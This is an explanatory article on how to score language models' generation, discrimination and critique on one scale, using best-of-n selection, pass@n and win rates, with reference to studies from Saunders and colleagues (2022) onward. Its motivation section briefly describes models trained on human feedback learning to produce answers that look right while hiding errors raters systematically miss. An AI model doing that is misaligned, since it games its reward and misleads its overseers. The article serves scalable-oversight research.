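# Measuring generation, discrimination and critique ability on a common scale

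## Three skills and the lack of a shared unit

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write an answer to a question, judge whether an answer is good, and explain what is wrong with an answer. Researchers call these skills generation, discrimination and critique. Each skill has its own natural score, so researchers can't tell whether a model judges better than it writes, or by how much, until both scores are in the same unit.

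### The three tasks

Summarising a text is a convenient example, and Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) used it for most of the OpenAI work reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. One of their texts is a story told by one of the subjects of a quiet king, who gives no orders and does whatever needs doing himself. It closes with thanks to "king Steve. Minecraft Steve." The task is to summarise the setting, and writing the answer is generation. The answer places the story in a medieval kingdom and describes the king as good and active.

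Discrimination means judging whether the summary contains a flaw, given the story and the summary. The correct answer here is yes. For critique, the model must state the flaw, which is that the summary doesn't mention that the setting is a video game. A model could correctly judge that the summary is flawed and still fail to state the flaw.

A model acts as a generator when it writes answers and as a judge when it assesses them (many papers say discriminator or verifier). Saunders and colleagues trained one model on all the tasks together so that the generator and the judge would have the same underlying knowledge. Otherwise, a difference between their scores might only reflect the use of a stronger model in one role.

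### Why OpenAI wanted the comparison

Developers train language models partly on human feedback, pushing them towards outputs that people rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. But few people can find every bug in a large program or every false statement in a long essay, so a model trained on their ratings may learn to write answers that look right but contain errors the raters systematically miss. The problem of supervising models on work that people struggle to check is called scalable oversight.

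Saunders and colleagues (2022) tested whether critiques written by a model could help people find a flaw that a colleague had deliberately hidden in a summary. People found the flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the critiques. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), AI assistance made less difference overall. Committees of human raters answered 62.5% of questions correctly without help, and 61.7% or 64.5% with help, depending on which of two kinds of assistance they had. On questions the model itself got wrong, where human oversight matters most, one of the two kinds lowered the committees' accuracy from 36.7% to 20.6%. This comparison is observational and the assistance did not consist specifically of critiques, so it does not contradict the 2022 result, but it does show that it is unsafe to assume AI assistance helps.

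A critique can also only help with flaws that the model can put into words. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a plain-language account of the same research, examines whether a model that correctly predicts a flaw can also produce a concrete critique that people understand. If it often cannot, human supervisors are missing information that the model has in some form. Measuring how much they are missing requires comparing discrimination with critique. Comparing each of these skills with generation shows whether anyone could use the model's verdicts or critiques to get better answers from it.

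### Why raw scores do not compare

Suppose a model answers 70% of a set of open questions correctly. It also gives correct yes/no verdicts on 70% of a set of answers, half of them good and half bad, and raters call 70% of its critiques helpful. The three figures measure different things, so they don't show that the model is equally good at all three tasks.

Take the verdicts first. Somebody who guesses at open questions gets almost none of them right, while a coin toss gets half of all balanced yes/no verdicts right. A common repair is to rescale. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compare several ways of putting benchmark scores on a common footing, one of which sets chance to 0 and a perfect score to 1:

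rescaled score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Suppose a model scores 0.70 both on open questions and on verdicts, where chance is 0.50. One way to correct for guessing is to rescale the scores so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1, with anything below chance counted as 0. The verdicts then score (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026), a study of how models acquire factual knowledge, instead subtracts the score that a judge would get by always giving the more likely verdict, which leaves 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. The open questions have a chance level near zero, so their score stays at 0.70 under either method. For the same model, discrimination minus generation is therefore 0 without a correction, −0.30 with rescaling and −0.50 with subtraction, and the data can't settle which of these is the true gap.

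The same verdicts can produce different scores under different scoring rules. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) showed models pairs of nearly identical proposals for machine learning experiments, one of which contained a planted flaw, and asked them to pick the sounder proposal. Each pair appeared twice, in opposite orders. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 66% when each presentation counted separately (chance is 50%) and 43% when it got credit only for being right both times (chance is 25%). Rescaling the scores so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1 narrows the difference but does not remove it, since they become roughly 0.32 and 0.24.

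Accuracy also depends on which answers the judge sees. If 70% of them are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 70% of the time without any skill. In the setting that Davidson and colleagues describe, only one candidate answer in ten is wrong, so a useful judge has to exceed 90%. The plausibility of the wrong answers matters too. As Davidson and colleagues point out, it is much easier to reject "Banana" as the capital of France than to reject "London". An experimenter can therefore raise a model's discrimination score by choosing less plausible wrong answers, without changing its generation score.

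The share of helpful critiques has a different defect, which is that its maximum depends on how many of the answers are flawed. Nobody can write a helpful critique of a flawless answer, yet Saunders and colleagues had their models criticise every answer. Their labellers found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the weakest models' outputs and in more than 30% of the strongest models' outputs. If 30% of a model's answers are flawless, no critic of those answers can exceed a helpfulness rate of 70%, which would be a mediocre result on a set of answers that all had flaws. The 2022 study also restricts the count to flawed answers, but the result is still a share of critiques, and it gives every helpful critique equal weight. One critique that the labellers accepted only pointed out that "principals" should read "principles", which was correct but reveals almost nothing about whether the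 summary was any good.

### Scoring the chosen answer

Generation, discrimination and critique can all be scored in one unit, the quality of the resulting answers. For discrimination and critique, the judge or critic chooses among the generator's answers, and the chosen answer is scored instead of the verdict or critique itself.

For summaries, the generator writes two summaries of the same story, and the experimenter records the average quality of such summaries as the generation score, G. The judge then picks the summary it considers less likely to be flawed, and the average quality of its picks over many stories is the discrimination score, D. For the critique score, C, the model writes a critique of each summary. A person decides whether each critique is valid and how serious a fault it identifies, and the experimenter scores the summary that fares better in this assessment in the same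 way as the others.

This kind of selection is called best-of-n: sample n answers to one question, let a judge pick one, and score the pick. Engineers already used it to get better output from models. What Saunders and colleagues added was to treat it as a measuring instrument, usually with n = 2. (How the score depends on n and on the judge's error rates is a matter of a short formula, which comes with the scoring of discrimination.)

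Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, use much the same design to test whether models can improve their answers by their own judgement alone. To measure generation, they sample several answers from the model and score one picked at random. To measure discrimination, they ask the model to pick the best of the same answers and score its pick with the same metric. Because both scores come from choosing one answer from the same set, they have the same highest and lowest possible values. They add that the two processes are very different and that their metrics are only proxies for the underlying abilities.

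*EnGRICH* (2026) similarly supplements direct scores for critiques with a test of their usefulness, because direct scores do not fully show whether anyone could act on a critique. With the critiques available, another model samples answers, selects among them and edits them, and the test measures how much the result improves on answering directly. Selecting gives a cleaner comparison with G because it leaves every answer as the generator wrote it, whereas editing also depends on the skill of the model doing the rewriting.

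After this conversion, D depends on the generator as well as the judge. If both summaries are flawless, or both are equally bad, the judge's choice cannot affect the score. The same judge may therefore get a different D on another generator's answers.

### Ground truth

All of this requires a ground truth, a way to determine how good the chosen answer is. This may be an answer key, a computer program or a human rater. Measuring critique requires a ground truth for both the answer and the critique.

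For some tasks, a program can do the grading. Saunders and colleagues had models add six-digit numbers, among other artificial exercises. If the problem is 505579 + 900050 and the answer given is 1505629, a valid critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. A few lines of code can check both the sum and the critique.

No such program exists for summaries, and human raters are a less reliable substitute than they may appear. Labellers working alone found something to criticise in 54% of the model's summaries, while labellers who could see model-written critiques found something in 78%. The share of apparently flawless summaries was therefore 46% or 22%, depending on whether the labellers had that help. Some of the additional criticism may have been petty or mistaken, so the lower figure is not necessarily more accurate. Either way, the score partly reflects the raters. Answer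 keys can also contain errors. After a review by people with graduate training in machine learning, Ebadian and colleagues estimated that 86% of the items in their benchmark were valid.

### The three gaps and their signs

Once G, D and C are in the same unit, we can subtract one from another. Saunders and colleagues, who credit Alex Gray with the name "generator-discriminator gap", define an XY gap as the amount by which Y exceeds X, so the GD gap is D − G. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of a generator's summaries are flawless, compared with 55% of the judge's picks and 48% of the picks made using critique.

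| Gap | Computed as | In the invented case | Meaning of a positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GD | D − G | 0.55 − 0.40 = +0.15 | The judge's picks are better than the average answer |
| GC | C − G | 0.48 − 0.40 = +0.08 | Picks made by critique are better than the average answer |
| CD | D − C | 0.55 − 0.48 = +0.07 | The judge's picks are better than picks made by critique |

A judge that chose blindly would do as well, on average, as a single answer from the generator. GD and GC should therefore be zero or more, and a clearly negative value means that the selection was worse than drawing lots. How large a GD gap to expect depends on the task. Saunders and colleagues mention hash functions, which scramble an input into a short code: computing the code is no harder than checking it, but working backwards from a code to an input is very hard, while checking a proposed input is easy. For CD their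 informal expectation was also zero or more, because people and models can often recognise things that they cannot justify. Most of us can tell a cat from a dog at a glance and would struggle to prove from a photograph that the animal is not a dog. (Their measurements came out positive on some tasks and negative on others.)

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses the word "gap" differently. It starts from pass@n, the share of questions for which at least one of n sampled answers is correct, and subtracts the share for which the selected answer is correct. If at least one of the two summaries is flawless for 64% of the stories in the invented case, this gap is 0.64 − 0.55 = 0.09. If a better judge then raises D from 0.55 to 0.60, this gap shrinks to 0.04 while the GD gap grows from 0.15 to 0.20. A large gap reflects well on the judge under the 2022 definition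 but badly under the 2025 one, so a reader who meets a "generation-verification gap" should check which quantity is subtracted from which. Here GD, GC and CD always have the meanings in the table.

### A running example

We can compare the scoring methods using one made-up case. A generator answers questions that each have a single correct answer. On every question, each answer it samples is independently correct with probability p = 0.80. A judge reads one answer at a time and accepts or rejects it. It accepts 85% of the correct answers (t = 0.85) and 50% of the wrong ones (f = 0.50).

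The judge is fairly reliable when an answer is right and no better than chance when it is wrong. A real generator's p would vary with the difficulty of the question. Holding p fixed keeps the arithmetic short and means that any disagreement between two methods about this model comes from the methods.

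## Scoring generation: a single sample or the best of many

In the running example, the generation score G is p, or 0.80. With a real model, an experimenter must decide how to grade an answer and which of the model's many possible answers to grade. Both decisions change the size of the gaps, and the choice of answers can also change their sign.

### Three measures of quality

Saunders and colleagues used three measures for summaries. Labellers rated summaries from 1 to 7, with 7 meaning perfect. The researchers also counted the share of summaries in which labellers found no flaw. The third measure was the win rate, which is how often labellers preferred a summary to another from a fixed source, usually the same generator.

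The rating is the only one of the three measures that records how good or bad a summary is. If a judge picks a mediocre summary over a terrible one, the average rating goes up. However, the step from 3 to 4 may not reflect the same difference in quality as the step from 6 to 7, and another group of raters may use the scale differently.

The share of flawless answers is easier to interpret. It equals accuracy when a program does the grading, and it matches the yes/no question that the judge answered in the 2022 study. But a summary with one misspelt word counts the same as a nonsensical one.

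Scoring by win rate against the generator sets G to 0.5 for every model, so results for small and large models fit on one graph. For the same reason, the win rate doesn't measure how good a model's answers are in absolute terms.

A hypothetical example shows how far the measures can differ. Suppose half of a generator's summaries deserve a 3, the other half deserve a 6, and none are flawless. If a perfect judge picks the better summary from each pair, three quarters of its picks will deserve a 6.

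| Measure | G | D | GD gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 4.5 | 5.25 | +0.75 |
| Share without a flaw | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win rate against the generator | 0.5 | 0.625 | +0.125 |

By the share of flawless summaries, this judge appears to add nothing.

Raters' mistakes also affect all three measures. In the 2022 study, labellers agreed on only about 75% of comparisons between answers. Random mistakes are less serious. If raters overlook the flaws in a random third of all flawed summaries, the measured share of flawless summaries rises for both G and D, and the gap between them shrinks by a third, say from 0.15 to 0.10. Saunders and colleagues worry more about flaws that raters miss systematically. A judge trained on such raters' labels could learn to rank summaries with those flaws higher, which would raise D without any improvement in the summaries.

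### Win rate when answers are right or wrong

For right/wrong answers, the win rate follows directly from accuracy. Let x be 1 if the chosen answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and let y be the same for the generator's answer that it competes with. A win counts as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0, so each comparison earns

(1 + x − y) / 2

This gives 1 when only the chosen answer is correct, 0 when only its competitor is correct, and ½ when both are right or both are wrong. Averaged over all comparisons, x becomes the accuracy of the chosen answers and y the accuracy of the generator:

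win rate = (1 + accuracy − generator's accuracy) / 2

The formula holds even if some questions are much harder than others, since it only involves averages.

A gap in win rate is therefore half the corresponding gap in accuracy. If 40% of a generator's answers and 55% of the judge's picks are correct, the accuracy gap is +0.15, but the win rate is 0.575, only 0.075 above the generator's 0.5. A reader who compares an accuracy gap in one paper with a win-rate gap in another, without converting them, would think one judge is twice as good as the other. An improvement from 80% to 95% also gives a win rate of 0.575, so a poor generator and a good one can have the same win rate.

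In the running example, a perfect judge choosing between two answers would pick a correct one 96% of the time, which gives a win rate of 0.58. This is well below the general cap of 0.75 for a choice between two, because most comparisons are ties.

### One answer, a vote or any correct answer

Once an experimenter has sampled and graded, say, 16 answers to each question, three numbers could reasonably serve as the generation score.

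The average over single samples is how often the model is right when a user asks once. A judge that picks among samples at random would get the same score on average, so this average is the natural baseline for measuring selection. Saunders and colleagues use it as G.

A majority vote takes the answer that occurs most often among the samples. It measures how much repeated sampling alone improves the model's accuracy, without a judge. It needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it does not work for summaries. It also needs more than two samples, because when two answers disagree, the choice between them is random. In the running example, a vote of two is therefore right 80% of the time, the same as a single answer.

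The third candidate is pass@n, which measures whether the model can produce a right answer at all. Nobody can obtain this score in practice without an answer key or another perfect judge, so it is a ceiling for selection. For a single question,

pass@n = 1 − (1 − p)^n

which gives 0.96 for two samples in the running example and 0.992 for three. The formula does not work with a benchmark's average accuracy in place of p. If the model always solves half of the questions and solves the other half 60% of the time, its average is still 0.80, but pass@2 is (1 + 0.84) / 2 = 0.92.

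Single-sample accuracy, majority-vote accuracy and the share of problems with at least one correct sample can differ widely. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 answers from Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, to each of 500 mathematics problems. A single sample was right about 27% of the time, the majority vote was right on 45% of the problems, and at least one sample was right on 88%.

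The vote stopped improving at about 64 samples. With enough samples, the vote picks the model's most common answer to each problem, so its accuracy can't exceed the share of problems for which that answer is correct. When the most common answer is wrong, more samples make the vote more likely to be wrong, even though they also make it more likely that at least one sample is correct. The correct answer doesn't need a majority, only more votes than any other answer. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but the vote still reached 45% accuracy because the wrong answers were spread across many different answers.

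With stronger models, there is a smaller gap between how often the majority vote is correct and how often at least one sample is. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested three open reasoning models on 150 competition problems, with 16 samples each. The vote was correct in 78.4% of cases, and at least one sample was correct in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the samples included a correct answer 43% of the time, so even a perfect judge of those samples could not have corrected most of the errors.

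Taking many samples per question is a poor way to make G more precise, and adding new questions works better. Answers to the same question share its difficulty, so they tend to be right or wrong together. If ρ is the correlation between them, n samples carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Bay and Yearick estimate ρ at 0.47 for Llama 3 8B on grade-school mathematics. At that value, 10,000 samples on one question contain about as much information about the model's average accuracy on such questions as two independent samples.

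### Sampling temperature

All of these scores depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks the next piece of text. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable one, so its samples are in principle identical. The single sample, the vote and pass@n then give the same score, and a judge can't improve it by choosing among the samples. A higher temperature makes the samples differ, so there is something to choose from, but it often makes each one less accurate.

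The best temperature therefore tends to rise with the number of samples. Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, cites results for OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, which did best at about 0.2 with one attempt and about 0.8 with a hundred. The optimum moves only because a benchmark mixes questions that respond differently to temperature. For any one question, pass@n rises whenever p does, so the same temperature is best for one sample and for a hundred. Across a benchmark, the model solves the easy questions anyway when it has many attempts, so the score depends on the hard ones. The usual explanation, that variety helps more when there are many attempts, is incomplete because it leaves out this mix of questions.

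In one of Jeong's numerical examples, half the questions are easy and half are hard. At temperature 0, the model solves the easy ones 60% of the time and the hard ones 25% of the time. At about 0.67, the rates are roughly 40% and 35%. The average single-sample success rate falls from 42.5% to 37.5%, while pass@10 rises from 97.2% to 99.0%. The best temperature commonly rises with the number of attempts, but not always, and Jeong also constructs a case in which it falls.

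*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) finds that a single temperature tuned to the number of samples usually does nearly as well as an optimal mixture of temperatures. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) reports that the best temperature range for majority voting differs between models and tends to be higher for models whose training data resemble the task.

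An experimenter can therefore enlarge the GD gap by sampling at a temperature that is bad for single answers. In their gap experiments, Saunders and colleagues sampled answers to the artificial exercises at temperature 1 and summaries at random non-zero temperatures. Elsewhere they judged 0.5 to be nearly optimal for a single sample, and found that temperature 0 improved accuracy on the artificial exercises. They also tried other settings for those exercises, which moved the win rates closer to 50% but did not change the results qualitatively. Lowering the temperature would therefore probably have given some of the measured benefit of the judge without using one. Also comparing D with a single answer at the model's best temperature would show how much.

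A higher pass@n also doesn't necessarily lead to better final answers. In *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026), models predicted a particular person's stance. Eliciting several different predictions at once more than doubled how often the right stance was among them, but final accuracy fell. With Gemini Flash, the right stance was present in 73.2% of cases, but the model selected it in only 34.8% of those, or about a quarter of all cases. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) describes a similar problem with voting, where a sampling method can make correct answers more probable but still hurt the vote if the most popular wrong answer gains even more.

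### How the baseline changes the sign

In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain (2026) had models answer each of 86 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, eight times and then pick one of their own answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer on 54.7% of the problems (its pass@8) and picked a correct one on 41.9%. Jain concludes that generation outpaces selection. On the scale used here, the model's picks score 41.9 − 54.7 = −12.8 points relative to pass@8.

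But no judge could have made this number positive, since nobody can pick a correct answer that isn't there. Whether selection helped at all depends on how a single sample scored. Jain's abstract does not state that score or define "headroom", but it does report that the model recovered 36% of its sampling headroom. If headroom means pass@8 minus a baseline b, then

(41.9 − b) / (54.7 − b) = 0.36

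and b is about 34.7%. This figure is derived, not reported. It does fit an average over all eight samples better than a majority vote or a single draw per problem. Either of those would get a whole number of problems right, and no whole number out of 86 gives a recovery of 36% (29 gives 39% and 30 gives 35%).

On this reading, the GD gap is about +7 points. The same picks are better than the model's average answer and worse than its best one, and Jain's data are compatible with both. The finer conclusions need more caution. Jain reports that the shortfall grows with the generator's ability, but compares only two models. A stronger outside judge improved selection by 3.5 points and a weaker one reduced it by 2.3, but these are differences of three and two problems out of 86.

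*Weaver* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen), named after a system that selects an answer by combining the verdicts of more than 30 models, also measures selection against the ceiling set by many samples. Llama 3.3 70B, given 100 attempts at each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, produced at least one correct answer on 82.8% of them. A majority vote was right on 45.5%, which is 2.6 points more than the first sample (42.9%). *Weaver* calls the 37.3-point difference between the ceiling and the majority vote the generation-verification gap. As before, this gap is large when selection is weak. *Mind the Gap* (2024) uses the term in the opposite sense, so that a better verifier makes the gap larger.

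The full paper, *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, has slightly different figures for the same model and questions, and includes a method in which a model checks its own answers. Subtracting each possible baseline in turn gives these gaps, in percentage points:

| Selection method | Correct | Minus single sample (42.9%) | Minus majority vote (47.4%) | Minus pass@100 (81.0%) |
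|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-verification | 43.1% | +0.2 | −4.3 | −37.9 |
| Majority vote | 47.4% | +4.5 | 0 | −33.6 |
| Weaver | 72.1% | +29.2 | +24.7 | −8.9 |

Self-verification is useless, harmful or very harmful, depending on the column. Weaver does choose better answers (+29.2), but it uses a panel of other models to judge them, so the gain is not evidence that Llama judges better than it writes.

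On multiple-choice questions, pass@n also rewards lucky guesses. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that the smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached 95.2% with 100 attempts at the same questions, well above the 70B model, although its majority vote was right on only 30.7%. Its individual answers were right 28.3% of the time, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and random guessing would reach almost 100% in 100 attempts. Lucky guesses therefore probably account for much of the 64.5-point gap between the smaller model's pass@100 and its majority vote. No judge could recognise those guesses as correct unless it could answer the questions itself.

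Dividing by the headroom puts models with different ceilings on one scale, but the baseline still matters. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) measures headroom from the majority vote:

(accuracy of picks − majority vote) / (pass@n − majority vote)

By this formula, self-verification in the table recovers −13% of the headroom, compared with 0.5% when measured from the single sample. Below, G is always the average single-sample score, and headroom is pass@n minus G.

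## Scoring discrimination by choosing among sampled answers

With G fixed as the average score of a single sample, an experimenter can measure discrimination by letting the judge choose among several samples. For each question, the experimenter has to:

1. sample n answers from the generator;
2. have the judge score each answer, or compare the answers with one another;
3. keep the answer that the judge ranks highest, or a random one of them if several tie;
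4. grade this answer in the same way as for G.

The average grade over all questions is D.

In the 2022 study, Saunders and colleagues asked the judge a yes/no question about whether the answer contains a flaw that someone could point out, a property they call critiqueability. They scored each answer by the probability the model gave to "yes" as opposed to "no", rather than by its verdict, and kept the answer with the lowest probability of a flaw. This ranks two answers even if the judge would label both flawed.

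The accuracy of the chosen answer depends on whether the judge scores answers separately or compares them. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had models grade their own solutions to programming and mathematics problems from 1 to 10, either one at a time or in pairs. For the paired grading, they ran a tournament that matched solutions with similar standings and gave clear wins more weight than narrow ones. The tournament improved the accuracy of the final answers by up to 10% over separate grading. Their explanation is that grades given in isolation have no common scale, so a plausible wrong solution may get an 8 in one call and a correct one a 7 in another.

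### Why not count correct verdicts?

Saunders and colleagues give two reasons for preferring this method to measuring the judge's accuracy. One is that accuracy requires calibration to each generator. They trained all their judges on the same set of labelled answers, but weak generators produce flawed answers much more often than strong ones. A judge that has mostly seen flawed answers will reject too many answers from a strong generator, which lowers its accuracy even if it ranks the answers well. Best-of-n needs no rejection threshold, so the judge's choices stay the same if its scores are all too low by the same amount.

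The other reason is that accuracy rewards a judge for knowing which questions are hard. Suppose a generator solves half of the questions 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A judge that accepted every answer to the easy questions and rejected every answer to the hard ones would be correct 90% of the time. But it could not tell two answers to the same question apart, so its choices would be no better than random and its GD gap would be zero.

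### Choosing between two answers

For right/wrong answers and n = 2, D follows from a short calculation. Let a be the judge's pairwise accuracy, which is how often it prefers the correct answer in a pair with one correct and one wrong answer, counting ties as half. If the generator answers a question correctly with probability p and the two samples are independent, there are three cases:

| The two answers | Probability | Chance that the pick is correct |
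|---|---|---|
| Both correct | p² | 1 |
| One correct, one wrong | 2p(1 − p) | a |
| Both wrong | (1 − p)² | 0 |

This gives D = p² + 2p(1 − p)a. Since p² equals p − p(1 − p), we can rewrite it as

D = p + p(1 − p)(2a − 1)

The first term is G, so the rest is the GD gap. The factor p(1 − p) depends only on the generator. The factor 2a − 1 describes the judge. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that guesses at random, and negative for one that tends to prefer wrong answers.

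For a judge that only accepts or rejects, 2a − 1 = t − f. The left side is the share of mixed pairs in which the judge prefers the correct answer minus the share in which it prefers the wrong one. It prefers an answer when it accepts that answer and rejects the other. Pairs in which it accepts both add equally to t and f, so they cancel in t − f.

In the running example, p = 0.80, t = 0.85 and f = 0.50. The pairwise accuracy is therefore 0.675, and

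D = 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.35 = 0.856

The GD gap is +0.056. A perfect judge would reach 0.96, so the headroom is 0.16, and this judge recovers 0.056 / 0.16 = 35% of it. In general,

headroom recovered = (D − G) / (pass@n − G)

With two answers per question and a fixed p, this always equals 2a − 1. It is the part of the result that depends on the judge alone.

The gap itself depends heavily on the questions. The same judge, with the same t and f throughout, would produce the following results:

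| How often the generator solves the questions | G | Headroom | GD gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them 50% of the time | 0.50 | 0.250 | +0.088 |
| All of them 80% of the time | 0.80 | 0.160 | +0.056 |
| All of them 95% of the time | 0.95 | 0.048 | +0.017 |
| Half of them always, half 60% of the time | 0.80 | 0.120 | +0.042 |
| 80% of them always, the rest never | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

In the last case, the two answers to each question are either both right or both wrong, so the judge's choice doesn't affect the score. A gap of zero can therefore mean either that the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones or that it never had one of each to choose from. G doesn't show which, since it is 0.80 in three of the five cases.

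Real benchmarks often contain many questions where choosing among sampled answers makes little difference. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), for example, Llama 3 8B almost never solves 44 of 128 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH. Across all 128 problems, ten attempts include a correct answer only 61% of the time.

Many papers report pairwise accuracy under the name AUROC (or AUC). *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines it as the probability that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. AUROC can be used directly in the formula only if both answers in each pair are to the same question. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Iyengar measured 0.79 when comparing answers across all tasks and 0.75 within each task. The verifier tended to give higher scores on easier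 tasks. At n = 2, the formula predicts that the verifier would recover 58% of the headroom using the pooled figure, and 50% using the within-task figure.

Pairwise accuracy can be much higher than in the running example. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), several verifiers chose the correct solution by majority vote in 87.9% of mixed pairs. That accuracy would recover about 76% of the headroom if the pairs were typical, but pairs that meet in a tournament may be harder or easier than random ones.

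### Choosing among more than two answers

For any n, a perfect judge reaches pass@n, which is 1 − (1 − p)^n for a single question. An imperfect judge gains less from extra answers, because they also give it more chances to pick a convincing wrong one.

For a yes/no judge, let q = tp + f(1 − p) be the share of all answers that it accepts. If it picks at random among the accepted answers, or among all of them when it accepts none, then

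D = (tp / q) × (1 − (1 − q)^n) + (1 − t)p × (1 − q)^(n − 1)

The first term is Iyengar's formula for a judge that gives no answer when it rejects every candidate. The second adds the random pick in those cases. As n grows, D approaches tp / q, the share of accepted answers that are correct. With the t and f of the running example, the results are:

| p | n | Perfect judge | D | GD gap | Headroom recovered |
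|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.960 | 0.856 | +0.056 | 35% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 1.000 | 0.872 | +0.072 | 36% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.360 | 0.256 | +0.056 | 35% |
| 0.20 | 8 | 0.832 | 0.298 | +0.098 | 15% |

On hard questions (p = 0.20), going from two answers to eight nearly doubles the gap but cuts the share of headroom recovered by more than half. A reader who looked at only one of these measures could therefore conclude that the judge had done better or worse, depending on the measure. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* reports a similar effect on unfamiliar geometry problems. When the number of samples rose from 8 to 16, the selected answers' shortfall from pass@n grew from 22.5 to 30.9 percentage points.

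The value of n can also change which judge looks better. Take a second judge that accepts only 35% of correct answers but never accepts a wrong one. Its t − f is also 0.35, so at n = 2 it gets the same D as the first judge. With eight answers per question and p = 0.20, it scores 0.519 and the first judge scores 0.298. The second judge rejects most correct answers, but it needs to accept only one, and eight candidates give it more chances to do so.

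Iyengar proves a related result for judges that give graded scores. As n grows, D approaches the share of correct answers among the very highest-scored ones. A large n therefore mostly tests how reliable the judge's highest scores are. Average pairwise accuracy can be a poor predictor of that reliability. In the geometry study, a verifier had an AUC of about 0.82 on a difficult set of problems, but it scored correct answers above the hardest wrong ones only 52% of the time.

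Saunders and colleagues used n = 2 for their main results, but they also tried larger values and found that the gap grew. Grading two answers takes human raters little effort, and the result converts directly into pairwise accuracy. A larger n is closer to how engineers use selection in practice, and a good judge makes more difference when there are more answers to choose from.

### The ceiling on win rates

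If the experimenter scores the judge's picks by win rate, even a perfect judge can't reach 100%. The maximum win rate depends on where the competing answer comes from.

Suppose the opponent is a random one of the same n answers. With probability 1/n it is the very answer that the judge picked, which counts as a tie and earns ½. Otherwise a perfect judge's pick wins, at best, every time. The highest possible win rate is therefore

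(1 − 1/n) × 1 + (1/n) × ½ = 1 − 1/(2n)

or 75% for n = 2. Saunders and colleagues give this cap for both D and C. They add that a human choosing the better of two summaries would reach exactly 75% if labellers never marked ties.

If the opponent is a fresh sample from the generator, there are n + 1 independent answers, each equally likely to be the best. The best one is among the judge's n candidates with probability n/(n + 1), or about 67% for n = 2. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the win rate cannot exceed this value and is close to it when the generator rarely repeats an answer.

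A 60% win rate with two candidates thus achieves 40% of the possible improvement over 50% in one design and 60% in the other. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the choice of opponent doesn't matter, because the win rate depends only on average accuracies. With n = 2, the maximum win rate is 62.5% in either design, reached only when p = 0.5.

### Letting a model choose among all its answers

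In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024, published at AAAI in 2025), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested a variant in which the model sees all the candidates at once and picks one by number.

Each model generated four answers per question at temperature 0.7 and then chose among them at temperature 0. Jiang and colleagues define DG-DIFF as D − G, so it is the same as the GD gap here, even though the letters in the name are reversed.

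They tested 14 models, including ten from the LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 families as well as GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. There were four tasks: GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (truthful question answering) and MT-Bench (following instructions, graded by GPT-4 on a scale from 0 to 10). These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Task | G | D | GD gap |
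|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | TriviaQA | 37.1 | 20.2 | −16.9 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | GSM8K | 42.5 | 36.6 | −5.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.3 | +0.7 |
| GPT-4-turbo | TruthfulQA | 77.4 | 79.1 | +1.7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | TriviaQA | 67.1 | 69.2 | +2.1 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | TriviaQA | 53.2 | 56.4 | +3.2 |

By their count, 54 of 56 tests failed to reject the hypothesis that discrimination is no better than generation. The two exceptions are the last two rows of the table. There are only 55 results, since they did not run GPT-4-turbo on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 would have graded itself. They conclude that models are not reliably better at choosing among their own answers than at producing them.

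The average gap was −0.8 points on GSM8K, −1.0 on TriviaQA, +0.1 on TruthfulQA, and −0.06 on MT-Bench's ten-point scale. A single model can dominate such averages. Without LLaMA-2 7B, the TriviaQA average would be +0.2.

The main results also leave out pass@4, so readers can't tell how much a perfect judge could have gained. GPT-4-turbo's gap on GSM8K was only 0.7 points, but the model already answered 93.6% of the questions correctly, so no judge could have added more than 6.4 points.

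### Scores below a random choice

A model that ignored the answers and always named the first one would score about the same as G, because the candidates come in random order. Ignoring the answers therefore doesn't explain why LLaMA-2 7B scored only 20.2% on TriviaQA, compared with 37.1% for a random choice.

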